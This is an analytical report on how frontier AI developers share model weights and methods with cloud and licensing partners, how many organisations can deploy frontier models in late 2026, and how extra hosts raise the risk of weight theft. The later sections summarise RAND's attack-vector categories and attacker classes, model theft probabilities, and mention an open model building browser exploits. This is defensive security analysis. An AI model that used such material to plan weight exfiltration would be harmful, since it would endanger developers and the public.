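# Sharing frontier AI weights and know-how with large partners, and the number of organisations able to deploy frontier AI

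## What frontier AI developers share with their partners

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let a few very large partners sell their frontier models, run them, adapt them or learn the methods behind them. This sharing could make a catastrophe more or less likely, for instance by changing how hard it is to steal a model or to switch off a dangerous one everywhere at once. The effect depends largely on what exactly the developers share, and the public descriptions of the deals are easy to misread on that point.

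### Weights, training, inference and know-how

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. In training, the developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, compare its guesses about the next word with the actual next word, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its guesses. Later rounds reward the model for solving problems or for behaving as the developer wants. Training accounts for most of the cost of making a model, and it produces a file. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a version of Google's Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters, another word for weights. At one or two bytes each, they would take up 1.2 to 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

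Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Computing each answer uses the weights, so the machines running the model must have them loaded in memory. A company that serves a model from its own data centre therefore has a copy of the weights there, in some form. Anyone who obtains the weights and has enough chips can run the model without having trained it or asking the developer.

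Know-how is the methods, code, and experience of what failed that an organisation needs to build and improve models. Developers can share it separately from the weights. A company may have a finished model but little idea how to make a better one. If it knows the methods but has no weights, it would still have to pay for training.

This report distinguishes four roles. A developer trains a frontier model. A host owns the machines that hold and run the weights, whether or not it controls the weights. A licensee has a contractual right to use a developer's models or methods in its own products. A deployer can decide by itself to put a frontier model into use. One company can have several of these roles, and a host need not be a deployer.

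### Four degrees of sharing

The deals differ in how much the partner receives.

1. *Resale.* The partner handles login and billing, and the developer runs the model. Requests go out to the developer's service and answers come back.
2. *Hosting.* The partner's machines hold the weights. Either the partner or the developer may operate the software that runs them.
3. *Adaptation or distillation.* The partner may change the model for its own purposes, usually by fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training. Or it may distil the model, which means training another model on its outputs so that the new one acquires some of the same abilities.
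4. *Research methods.* The partner also receives know-how, and with it some of what it would need to build a frontier model of its own.

These forms of sharing only roughly build on one another. A partner can distil a model without ever having held its weights, because distillation requires only the model's outputs.

The scale also describes a single agreement, and a developer usually has several. Frontier developers rent much of their computing, often from the same companies that resell their models. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also agreed that summer to run its services on Google's cloud, and that it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own AI chips. So even when a contract covers only resale, the weights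 may sit in a building the developer does not own.

### Claude on three clouds

Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, the three largest American cloud providers. The arrangements range from plain resale to hosting in which the partner operates everything.

AWS customers can choose between two products. Claude Platform on AWS is resale. AWS says in its documentation that it handles authentication, access control and billing, while Anthropic operates the service. It also warns that requests may go to Anthropic's primary cloud and that data may be stored entirely outside AWS. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from many makers, is hosting. In a guide for start-ups, AWS describes Bedrock as operated entirely by AWS, with customers' data inside the AWS security boundary.

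Bedrock gets new models as well as older ones. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, AWS (2026) offered it through both products. Anthropic applies extra rules on data retention, safety review and access to this model, wherever a customer buys it. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced Claude Mythos 5.2, which is not offered to the general public, for vetted government security teams in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud region for US government work. The weights are presumably on Amazon's machines there too.

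Google Cloud has the same two options. Google already ran Claude itself, and in October 2026 *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced a second version that Anthropic manages.

Microsoft gets less. Customers of Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, can also choose between two versions of Claude, but Anthropic operates both. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes one as an Anthropic service on Azure infrastructure and the other as an Anthropic service on Anthropic's own. Microsoft hosts the first without running the software, and resells the second. Only some models from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines run on Azure. Fable and Mythos, the most capable lines, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. This may change, since Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* lists equal model coverage on Azure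 as an aim.

A partner that operates the software, rather than only hosting the weights, has some say over how long a model stays in use, although the contracts that limit this are private. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the dates on which old Claude models will stop working, but those dates apply only to services that Anthropic operates. Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own schedules.

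These documents are much weaker evidence about who can access the weights than they seem, because the companies wrote them for customers who want to know who will see their prompts. The statement that "AWS operates the inference stack" does not establish that AWS staff can copy the weights, since an operator could run a model inside confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated in use so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Similarly, Anthropic's role as operator on Azure does not establish that Microsoft's staff cannot copy the weights. "Hosting" here means only that the weights are on the partner's machines.

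The same documents do help explain why developers go beyond resale. Large customers would rather deal with an operator they have already approved. A business that uses Bedrock inherits Amazon's security certifications, including the one that US federal agencies require. InfoQ (2026) quoted an engineer who expected Anthropic's role as operator on Azure to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise", whereas companies found OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs itself, much easier to approve. A developer that insists on running its own model loses some sales to these customers.

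### OpenAI's models on three clouds

Until 2026, Azure had the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other businesses through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. That exclusivity ended in April, and by October OpenAI was selling to customers of all three large American clouds (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*).

Microsoft runs the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, so it fully hosts them. Amazon offers OpenAI's models through Bedrock, which it describes as entirely its own operation. If that description holds for OpenAI's models as it does for Claude, Amazon fully hosts them too.

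OpenAI's arrangement with Google is newer and less clear. On 21 October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *OpenAI models are coming to Google Cloud*, that its frontier models would appear in Google's model catalogue. The service began as a private preview for selected businesses and included GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable of the three models offered. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) reports Google's statement that the models run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, and adds that neither company has disclosed who runs the software day to day. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, writes that Google Cloud processes the requests. This weakly suggests that Google runs the service, but it would be equally true if OpenAI ran it on Google's machines, as Anthropic does on Microsoft's. Either way, Google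 hosts the models and now holds the weights of a direct competitor to Gemini. Google listed confidential computing for these models as still to come.

OpenAI also has at least one arrangement that looks like simple resale. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that within weeks, customers of the cloud company Oracle would be able to spend eligible Oracle credits on OpenAI's models, and presented this as a more convenient way to buy them.

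### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and methods

Microsoft is both a host and a licensee, with rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP). It is the only partner in these deals with a publicly stated right to research methods.

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) is the fullest public account of those rights. It dates from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business and Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 per cent. Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined milestone at which AI would match people across most intellectual work. Microsoft's rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models and systems, were to end when an independent panel of experts verified AGI, or after 2030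 if no panel had done so by then.

The announcement's definition of Research IP excludes model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code, and IP related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft holds rights to these items separately ("Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights"), so those rights do not expire with the research right. Many summaries get this backwards and treat the list as things Microsoft may not have. OpenAI did not give an end date for each item. The natural reading is that weights and inference code belong with "models", so the rights to them run through 2032, which would mean that Microsoft keeps the weights for longer than the methods.

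OpenAI counted models intended only for internal use or research as research IP, which is hard to reconcile fully with the exclusion of weights from that category. It probably means that Microsoft's access to unreleased models depends on the shorter research right, and its access to released models on the longer one. If so, and if OpenAI chooses at some point not to release its best model, the research clause determines whether Microsoft can have it.

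The October terms also let Microsoft build on what it receives. Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. These thresholds only make sense if Microsoft may use OpenAI's IP to train its own models. Since Microsoft also has rights to the weights and finetuning code, the licence clearly covers adaptation.

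OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement in April 2026. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the new terms, which Microsoft also published on its blog. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products" through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could grant a similar one to others. OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud.

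Neither company mentioned research IP. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, which would mean Microsoft still has the right to OpenAI's confidential methods. But the companies said the new agreement was meant to simplify their arrangement, and a separate research right tied to a panel's verdict on AGI is the kind of clause that simplification might remove. The end date is also uncertain. The new terms make OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft independent of its technological progress. Foley takes this to mean that the AGI condition has gone, but that term concerns payments. If the condition has also gone from the research clause, Microsoft's right to the methods would run through 2030. The October position is the last one on public record, and the research right seems somewhat more likely than not to have survived in some form.

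### Apple and Gemini

Apple's deal with Google is different because Apple uses Gemini to make models for its own products and does not sell access to it. Apple's statements and journalists' reports differ on the most important point, whether Apple holds Gemini's weights.

In January 2026, Google and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and other features, would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology (Google, *Joint statement from Google and Apple*, 2026). In June, Apple introduced five such models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple's Amar Subramanya gave the most specific account, saying that four of the five were trained on proprietary data and then "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models" (MacRumors, *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, 2026). This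 is distillation, which does not require a copy of Gemini.

Press reports go further than this. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation* summarises an article in The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that Apple has full access to Gemini inside its own data centres and can train smaller models on Gemini's answers and written reasoning. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects other press reports that Google modified the 1.2-trillion-parameter model to run on Apple's servers, that Apple will fine-tune Google's models, and that Apple pays about $1 billion a year. If these reports are right, Apple hosts Gemini's weights and may adapt them. Apple's June statements are consistent with this, but equally consistent with Google having sent only outputs. The deal may not even be a licence, since the Financial Times reported that the companies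 structured it as a cloud-computing contract.

Apple also uses Google as a host for its most demanding features. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these workloads run on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, with several layers of protection that include confidential computing. Apple keeps complete control of the software, and its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. The protections are meant for users' data, but the arrangement is a working example of a host owning the machines without controlling what runs on them.

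### The deals compared

A dash in the table means that the statements and reports above do not mention that kind of sharing. The contracts are private and may include more kinds.

| Arrangement | Resale | Hosting | Adaptation or distillation | Research methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS; Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud; Anthropic-hosted Claude in Foundry | Yes | – | – | – |
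| Azure-hosted Claude in Foundry | Yes | Yes; Anthropic operates | – | – |
| Claude on Bedrock; Google-managed Claude | Yes | Yes; partner operates | – | – |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | Yes | Yes, if Bedrock works as it does for Claude | – | – |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Yes | Yes; operator undisclosed | – | – |
| OpenAI models through Oracle credits | Yes | – | – | – |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes | Yes; Microsoft operates | Yes, under rights that run through 2032 | Yes in October 2025, through 2030 at the latest; unmentioned in April 2026 |
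| Apple and Google's Gemini | No | Reported | Distillation stated by Apple; fine-tuning reported | – |

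## How many organisations can deploy a frontier model

A deployer must be able to decide by itself to put a frontier model into use. Amazon does not qualify merely because it runs Claude in its own data centres, nor does Microsoft merely because it has rights to OpenAI's weights. The number of organisations that can deploy a frontier model in late 2026 is four, six, or too many to count, depending on the cutoff used.

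### What deployment takes

A deployer needs the weights, enough chips to run them, serving software, staff, and the freedom to act.

The number of chips an organisation needs depends on how many people it wants to serve. One copy of a large model needs little hardware. Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers (Patience, 2026, in *Patience on AI*). Serving millions of customers takes whole data centres, which are scarce. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, roughly estimated that the world's capacity to run models grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. The chips are also unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power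 since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

Serving software splits a model across many chips and handles many requests at once. Good serving software is available to anyone, but a model tuned for one kind of chip may run badly on another. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easily other companies could run it at first, since Amazon optimised it for its own chips. A deployer needs engineers to solve problems like this, keep the service running and watch for misuse.

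An organisation's freedom to use a model can have both legal and practical limits. A contract may limit what a host can do with the weights, a government may restrict access, and a developer that rents its chips depends on the owner to keep them running. The big cloud companies already have the chips, software and staff, so whether they can deploy a frontier model depends on whether they have the weights and are free to use them.

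### Four counts for late 2026

Counting the organisations that can deploy a frontier model requires deciding which models qualify. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 slightly behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. Patience also includes Meta, whose first frontier model was Muse Wonder, released in October.

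On headline scores alone, it is hard to justify counting Google and leaving out Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google's Gemini 4 Argon ties with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with the same Claude model at its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights.

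Test results from Amazon (2026) suggest that Kimi's headline benchmark scores overstate its ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, ahead of Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). But on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon had kept out of Ergo's training data, Kimi scored 58.6, behind Opus 5.5 (85.3) and GPT-6 Astra (80.8). The table therefore lists Moonshot as uncertain.

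| Definition | Clear cases | Uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a frontier model | 4: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Microsoft, Moonshot, xAI |
| Holds the weights of one | 6: the same four, Amazon, Microsoft | Apple, Moonshot, xAI, firms that rent data centres to developers |
| May adapt one | 5: the same four, Microsoft | Apple, Moonshot, xAI |
| Can release one without another firm's consent | 4: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Microsoft, Moonshot, xAI |

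If Kimi K3.1 Pro is a frontier model, the last three rows have no upper limit. Anyone with enough storage can hold the weights and, subject to Moonshot's licence terms, modify them and deploy the result.

Microsoft may be close to training a frontier model. In October it announced MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told staff that it beat the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train (凤凰网科技, *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*, 2026, citing Business Insider). But GPT-5.6 was no longer OpenAI's best generation, and MAI-Base-2 had only been through pre-training, the stage before a model gains much of its skill at reasoning and working as an agent.

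Microsoft released its latest finished models on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) puts one of them, MAI Code 2, at 98 per cent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol and 96 per cent of that of Opus 5.5, at a much lower price. This is close to the frontier in coding, but the release includes no general model of the same standard.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is uncertain for lack of recent evidence. Its Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's best model in July 2025, in the data behind Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Patience does not name xAI among the companies at the frontier in October 2026.

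The published terms leave Microsoft's place in the last row partly unclear. Microsoft already puts OpenAI's released models into its own products, but it is unclear whether Microsoft could release a model that OpenAI had decided to hold back. A second deployer would matter most in that case. Amazon has no publicly stated right to change Claude or to release it on its own authority, so it is listed only as a holder.

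Anthropic and OpenAI are also less independent than the table suggests. A few of their data-centre providers, acting together, could stop them from serving a model at scale, regardless of the consent terms in their contracts. Google is in a much stronger position because it has a large cloud of its own.

### What a licence adds

A licence adds one organisation to the number with a frontier model if the partner would otherwise have had none. If the partner would have built its own, the licence may leave the number of deployers unchanged and reduce the number of developers by one (the substitution effect).

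Suppose that a partner would build its own frontier model with probability *p* if it had no licence, and with probability *q* if it had one. The licence then changes the expected number of developers by *q* − *p*. The effect on deployers depends on the terms:

- If the partner may release the licensed model on its own authority, it is a deployer for certain, and the expected number of deployers rises by 1 − *p*.
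- If it may not, it becomes a deployer only by building its own model, so the number of deployers also changes by *q* − *p*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rich company has a 0.6 chance of building a frontier model without a licence (*p*) and a 0.2 chance with one (*q*). A licence with release rights then adds 0.4 deployers and removes 0.4 developers on average, while one without release rights removes 0.4 of each. For a company that could never build a frontier model, *p* and *q* are both zero, so a licence adds one deployer if it includes release rights and none otherwise. If what the partner learns or earns under the licence helps it to build a model, *q* can be larger than *p*.

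Apple is the best candidate for substitution. It has the money to train a frontier model and was already making its own smaller models when it turned to Gemini, but there is little sign that it was about to try. If Google had refused, Apple could have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic, so its *p* for Google's licence alone was probably low. Nothing public suggests that Apple is allowed to offer Gemini to others without Google's approval. The deal gave many more users access to Gemini's abilities but probably didn't change either count by much.

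For some years Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models instead of building its own frontier models, and then it reversed course. During the exclusive partnership it trained mostly small models. Phi-3.5-MoE, released in August 2024, used about one-seventieth of the training compute of GPT-4, which was then more than a year old, according to Epoch data used by Edwards and Emberson. Microsoft designed the Phi models to be small, so the comparison only shows where it put its effort. Its contract with OpenAI also played a part. Suleyman has said that Microsoft was "set free" from contractual limits on building frontier models, a change that IntuitionLabs dates to roughly early 2026.

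Microsoft's large in-house models followed within months. In June it launched MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model that it trained without distilling other companies' models, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The Stack read the launch as a declaration that Microsoft would not replace its dependence on OpenAI with a similar dependence on Anthropic. But Microsoft kept the licence, and Microsoft 365 Copilot still runs on OpenAI's models. This suggests that the restrictive clause did more than the licence to keep Microsoft from building large models. The licence may even have helped afterwards, since Suleyman's comparison with GPT-5.6 used technical information that Microsoft had about OpenAI's models.

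Amazon hosts Claude and OpenAI's models but still built its own, Ergo. Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's own held-out tasks, about 15 points below GPT-6 Astra but ahead of the previous-generation models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Hosting gives a company revenue from other companies' models but little control over them, so it was never likely to replace an in-house programme.

These three cases count against the idea that licensing reliably keeps large partners out of the race, though the sample is small and nobody can observe what the companies would have done without their deals. A partner rich enough to have a high *p* has good commercial reasons to keep building, and a plain licence does not remove those reasons.

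### How far open-weight models lag behind

A licence matters less if the partner could soon download an equally good open-weight model. Epoch AI's latest general estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier, by Edwards and Emberson, is four months, up slightly from three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was six months if they required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher.

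On 3 December 2026, according to Raschka's more recent figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the public frontier of 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures probably understate how far open models lag. Edwards and Emberson point out that makers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder to public benchmarks. Closed developers also sometimes have stronger models that they have not released. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. According to FutureSearch, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

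Estimates of the lag in hacking ability fall in between. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A reasonable summary of all these estimates is about half a year, give or take a few months.

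Suppose Google had licensed Gemini 4 Argon to a new partner in October 2026. Going by the headline scores, the partner could have downloaded a rough equivalent in early November without the licence. If the private benchmarks are a better guide, it would have had to wait until the summer of 2027. Once an equivalent can be downloaded, the licence no longer affects who can run a model of that standard, so refusing it would have delayed the partner only until then.

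This argument applies to one model at a time. A licence that covers each new model as it appears keeps the partner about half a year ahead of what it could download, for as long as the contract runs. That lead can matter a great deal if the danger comes from the first model with a given ability, or if defenders need the time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. Trailing models are already dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

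The lag could also lengthen, because it depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to release the weights of their best models for free. If they stopped, a licence could become the only way for most organisations to deploy a model near the frontier.

### How concentrated use is

Far more organisations could run a capable model than build one, but business use remains concentrated among a few developers. The most quoted figure, from the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), is that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of US enterprises' API usage. The paper's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so stands to benefit if the concentration looks alarming.

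The article credits the estimate to the year-end report of Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm. Aigazine's summary of that report puts Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 and Google at 21. These do add up to 88. Meta had 8 per cent, leaving about 4 for everyone else.

So the figure was nine months old when the Forum published it, and older than Muse Wonder, Kimi K3 and Ergo. It also comes from Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, the company at the top of the list, in several funding rounds (TechBriefly, 2025). In the middle of the same year, Menlo Ventures (2025) had put the three companies' shares at 32, 25 and 20 per cent, or 77 per cent together. That survey covered only 150 technical decision-makers, and some of the rise to 88 per cent may come from a change in who answered.

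Another venture firm, a16z, found in its survey that OpenAI took about 56 per cent of enterprise spending on models, with Anthropic and Google gaining. Menlo had a different company in first place, but its mid-year figures measure usage rather than spending. Both firms found the same three companies well ahead of the rest.

Neither survey can show how many organisations can deploy a frontier model. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock presumably appears under Anthropic, although Amazon runs the model. API figures also leave out models that companies download and run themselves. The 88 per cent is best read as a measure of how much business depends on three developers' models, regardless of who runs them.

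## How additional copies and hosts expose weights to theft

When a developer lets Amazon, Google or Microsoft host a model, thieves can also target the host's machines, staff and suppliers. They need only one copy of the weights, so stealing it from a host is as useful to them as stealing it from the developer. They can then run the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch off the stolen copy.

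### RAND's framework for weight security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, provides a widely used framework for weight security. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods of getting closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though examples specific to AI systems were scarce.

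RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
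| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Many state intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The strongest states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either takes about as much investment, although a disgruntled employee rarely has a million dollars or nine other people to help. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the five classes unchanged.

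RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the matching class of operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations in OC5. The benchmarks include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5, which requires protection against the strongest attackers, was not feasible for a model connected to the internet, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop. A model on sale to the public has to be connected to the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a purpose-built SL5 facility, with drawbacks such as limited connectivity and fixed software, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at a formal standard. Neither is evidence that any host has such a facility.

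### Which risks grow with the number of hosts

The table sorts RAND's categories by whether a second host gives an attacker an opportunity that the first did not. RAND did not sort them this way.

| Category | Vectors | Effect of another host |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Grows: another copy of the weights, and another configuration to get wrong |
| Physical access | 7 | Grows: more buildings |
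| Human intelligence | 5 | Grows: more staff whom an attacker could bribe or pressure |
| Misuse of existing credentials | 4 | Grows: more accounts with some access |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Grows: more networks and sites |
| Supply chain | 3 | Mixed: the host's own vendors are new, but hosts share many suppliers |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Hardly changes where hosts run the same software |
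| Undermining access control | 4 | Hardly changes where hosts rely on the same security protocols |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Hardly changes: these mostly exploit common AI software or the model's own outputs |

Exposure grows with the number of hosts for five categories, which contain 22 of the 38 vectors, and hardly changes for three categories, which contain 13. These counts are a poor measure of the risk, because one easy vector can matter more than ten hard ones. The "hardly changes" rows also hold only if every host fixes its software equally quickly. If a new host takes a month longer than the others to install an update, attackers have an extra month to exploit a flaw that the others have closed.

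RAND's experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. They gave amateurs a 20 to 40 per cent chance of exploiting additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and gave both classes of state operation a chance of more than 80 per cent. For vendors with access to information, the ratings ran from at most 20 per cent for amateurs to between 60 and 80 per cent for OC5, the most capable class. The experts assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the ratings are not the chances of stealing a frontier model. They support the narrower claim that extra copies and outside vendors are weaknesses, and that attackers other than states could exploit extra copies.

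### Fewer copies and fewer people

Two of RAND's urgent recommendations apply to sharing: developers should move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of closely monitored systems, and they should reduce the number of people with access. Nevo and colleagues found that frontier companies had not yet fully done either. Centralising comes first because many other protections depend on monitoring, and a security team can't monitor copies it doesn't know about. Even if every other copy is very well secured, an attacker could steal a forgotten one, such as a backup or a file left over from training.

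Some experts told RAND that nobody could secure the weights unless the number of people with authorised access fell sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult. A strict limit on access is harder to keep with several hosts, since each has its own engineers working on the machines. Confidential computing could in principle prevent those engineers from accessing the weights.

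RAND's advice concerns copies and systems, and the number of hosts is only a rough guide to how many of either exist. One cloud company might run a model in twenty data centres, while three small hosts might run it in one each. The cloud company would have more buildings to guard, but the three hosts would involve more separate sets of administrators, suppliers and security rules, most of them outside the developer's direct control.

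Developers have added hosts since RAND began this work. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quoted an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. By late 2026 Google also hosted OpenAI's models, and Amazon very probably did too.

### The chance of at least one theft

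Let *p* now be the chance that someone steals the weights from a given host within a year. Each host avoids theft with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *n* hosts and thefts from them are independent, the chance that all avoid theft is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *n* × *t*.

Suppose *p* is 2 per cent, an illustrative figure, since nobody has a good estimate. Over five years, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent, with one host and 1 − 0.98^15, or 26.1 per cent, with three. The second host adds about nine percentage points and the third about eight.

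The effect of extra hosts depends heavily on *p*:

| Annual chance of theft per host | One host, five years | Three hosts, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 79.4% |
| 30% | 83.2% | 99.5% |

If every host is very secure, going from one to three triples the risk of theft, but the risk stays small. If every host is very insecure, the weights will probably be stolen anyway. Extra hosts add the most percentage points of risk between these extremes, when each host has around a 10 per cent chance of theft a year. So someone who thinks that a top-priority operation by a strong state would almost certainly succeed against any host has little reason to worry that extra hosts increase that threat. The number of hosts matters more for attackers who often fail, such as crime syndicates and ordinary state operations.

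Hosts also differ in how secure they are. Suppose two hosts each have a 0.5 per cent annual chance of theft and a third has a 5 per cent chance. The five-year risk is 26.4 per cent, almost the same as for three hosts at 2 per cent. Removing the weak host would cut the risk to 4.9 per cent, while removing a strong one would barely reduce it. A developer choosing partners should therefore care at least as much about the security of the weakest partner as about the number of partners.

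### Shared software, suppliers and attackers

Real hosts are not independent. They use much of the same software, and attackers who want the weights may try all of them.

Flaws in shared software can expose every host at once. If they account for about half of each host's 2 per cent annual risk (a 1 per cent chance of a shared failure and a 1.01 per cent chance of a separate failure at each host), the five-year risk with three hosts is 18.3 per cent instead of 26.1 per cent. If all the risk came from shared flaws, it would be 9.6 per cent, the same as with a single host, because a thief who can get into all three hosts gains nothing from the second and third copies.

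So if the estimate of *p* is right for each host, shared weaknesses mean that the formula that assumes independence overstates the risk of theft. In this example the true figure lies between 9.6 and 26.1 per cent. Oddly, this means theft is more likely with hosts that use very different chips and software than with identical ones, if each host is equally secure on its own.

This does not make shared software safe, and sharing may be one reason why *p* is high. Strong attackers invest in finding flaws in popular software because they can reuse them, and RAND notes that each further use may take few extra resources. WannaCry, malware that exploited one such flaw, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Software for running AI models was also less secure in 2024 than most software engineers were used to.

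When hosts face the same attackers, this can raise or lower the overall risk of theft. A state can mount only a handful of OC5 operations, so it may choose a single host to attack. In that case, an additional host raises the risk only if it is easier to break into than the existing ones. But the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, enough to try every host. They can also learn from a failed attempt at one host before trying the next.

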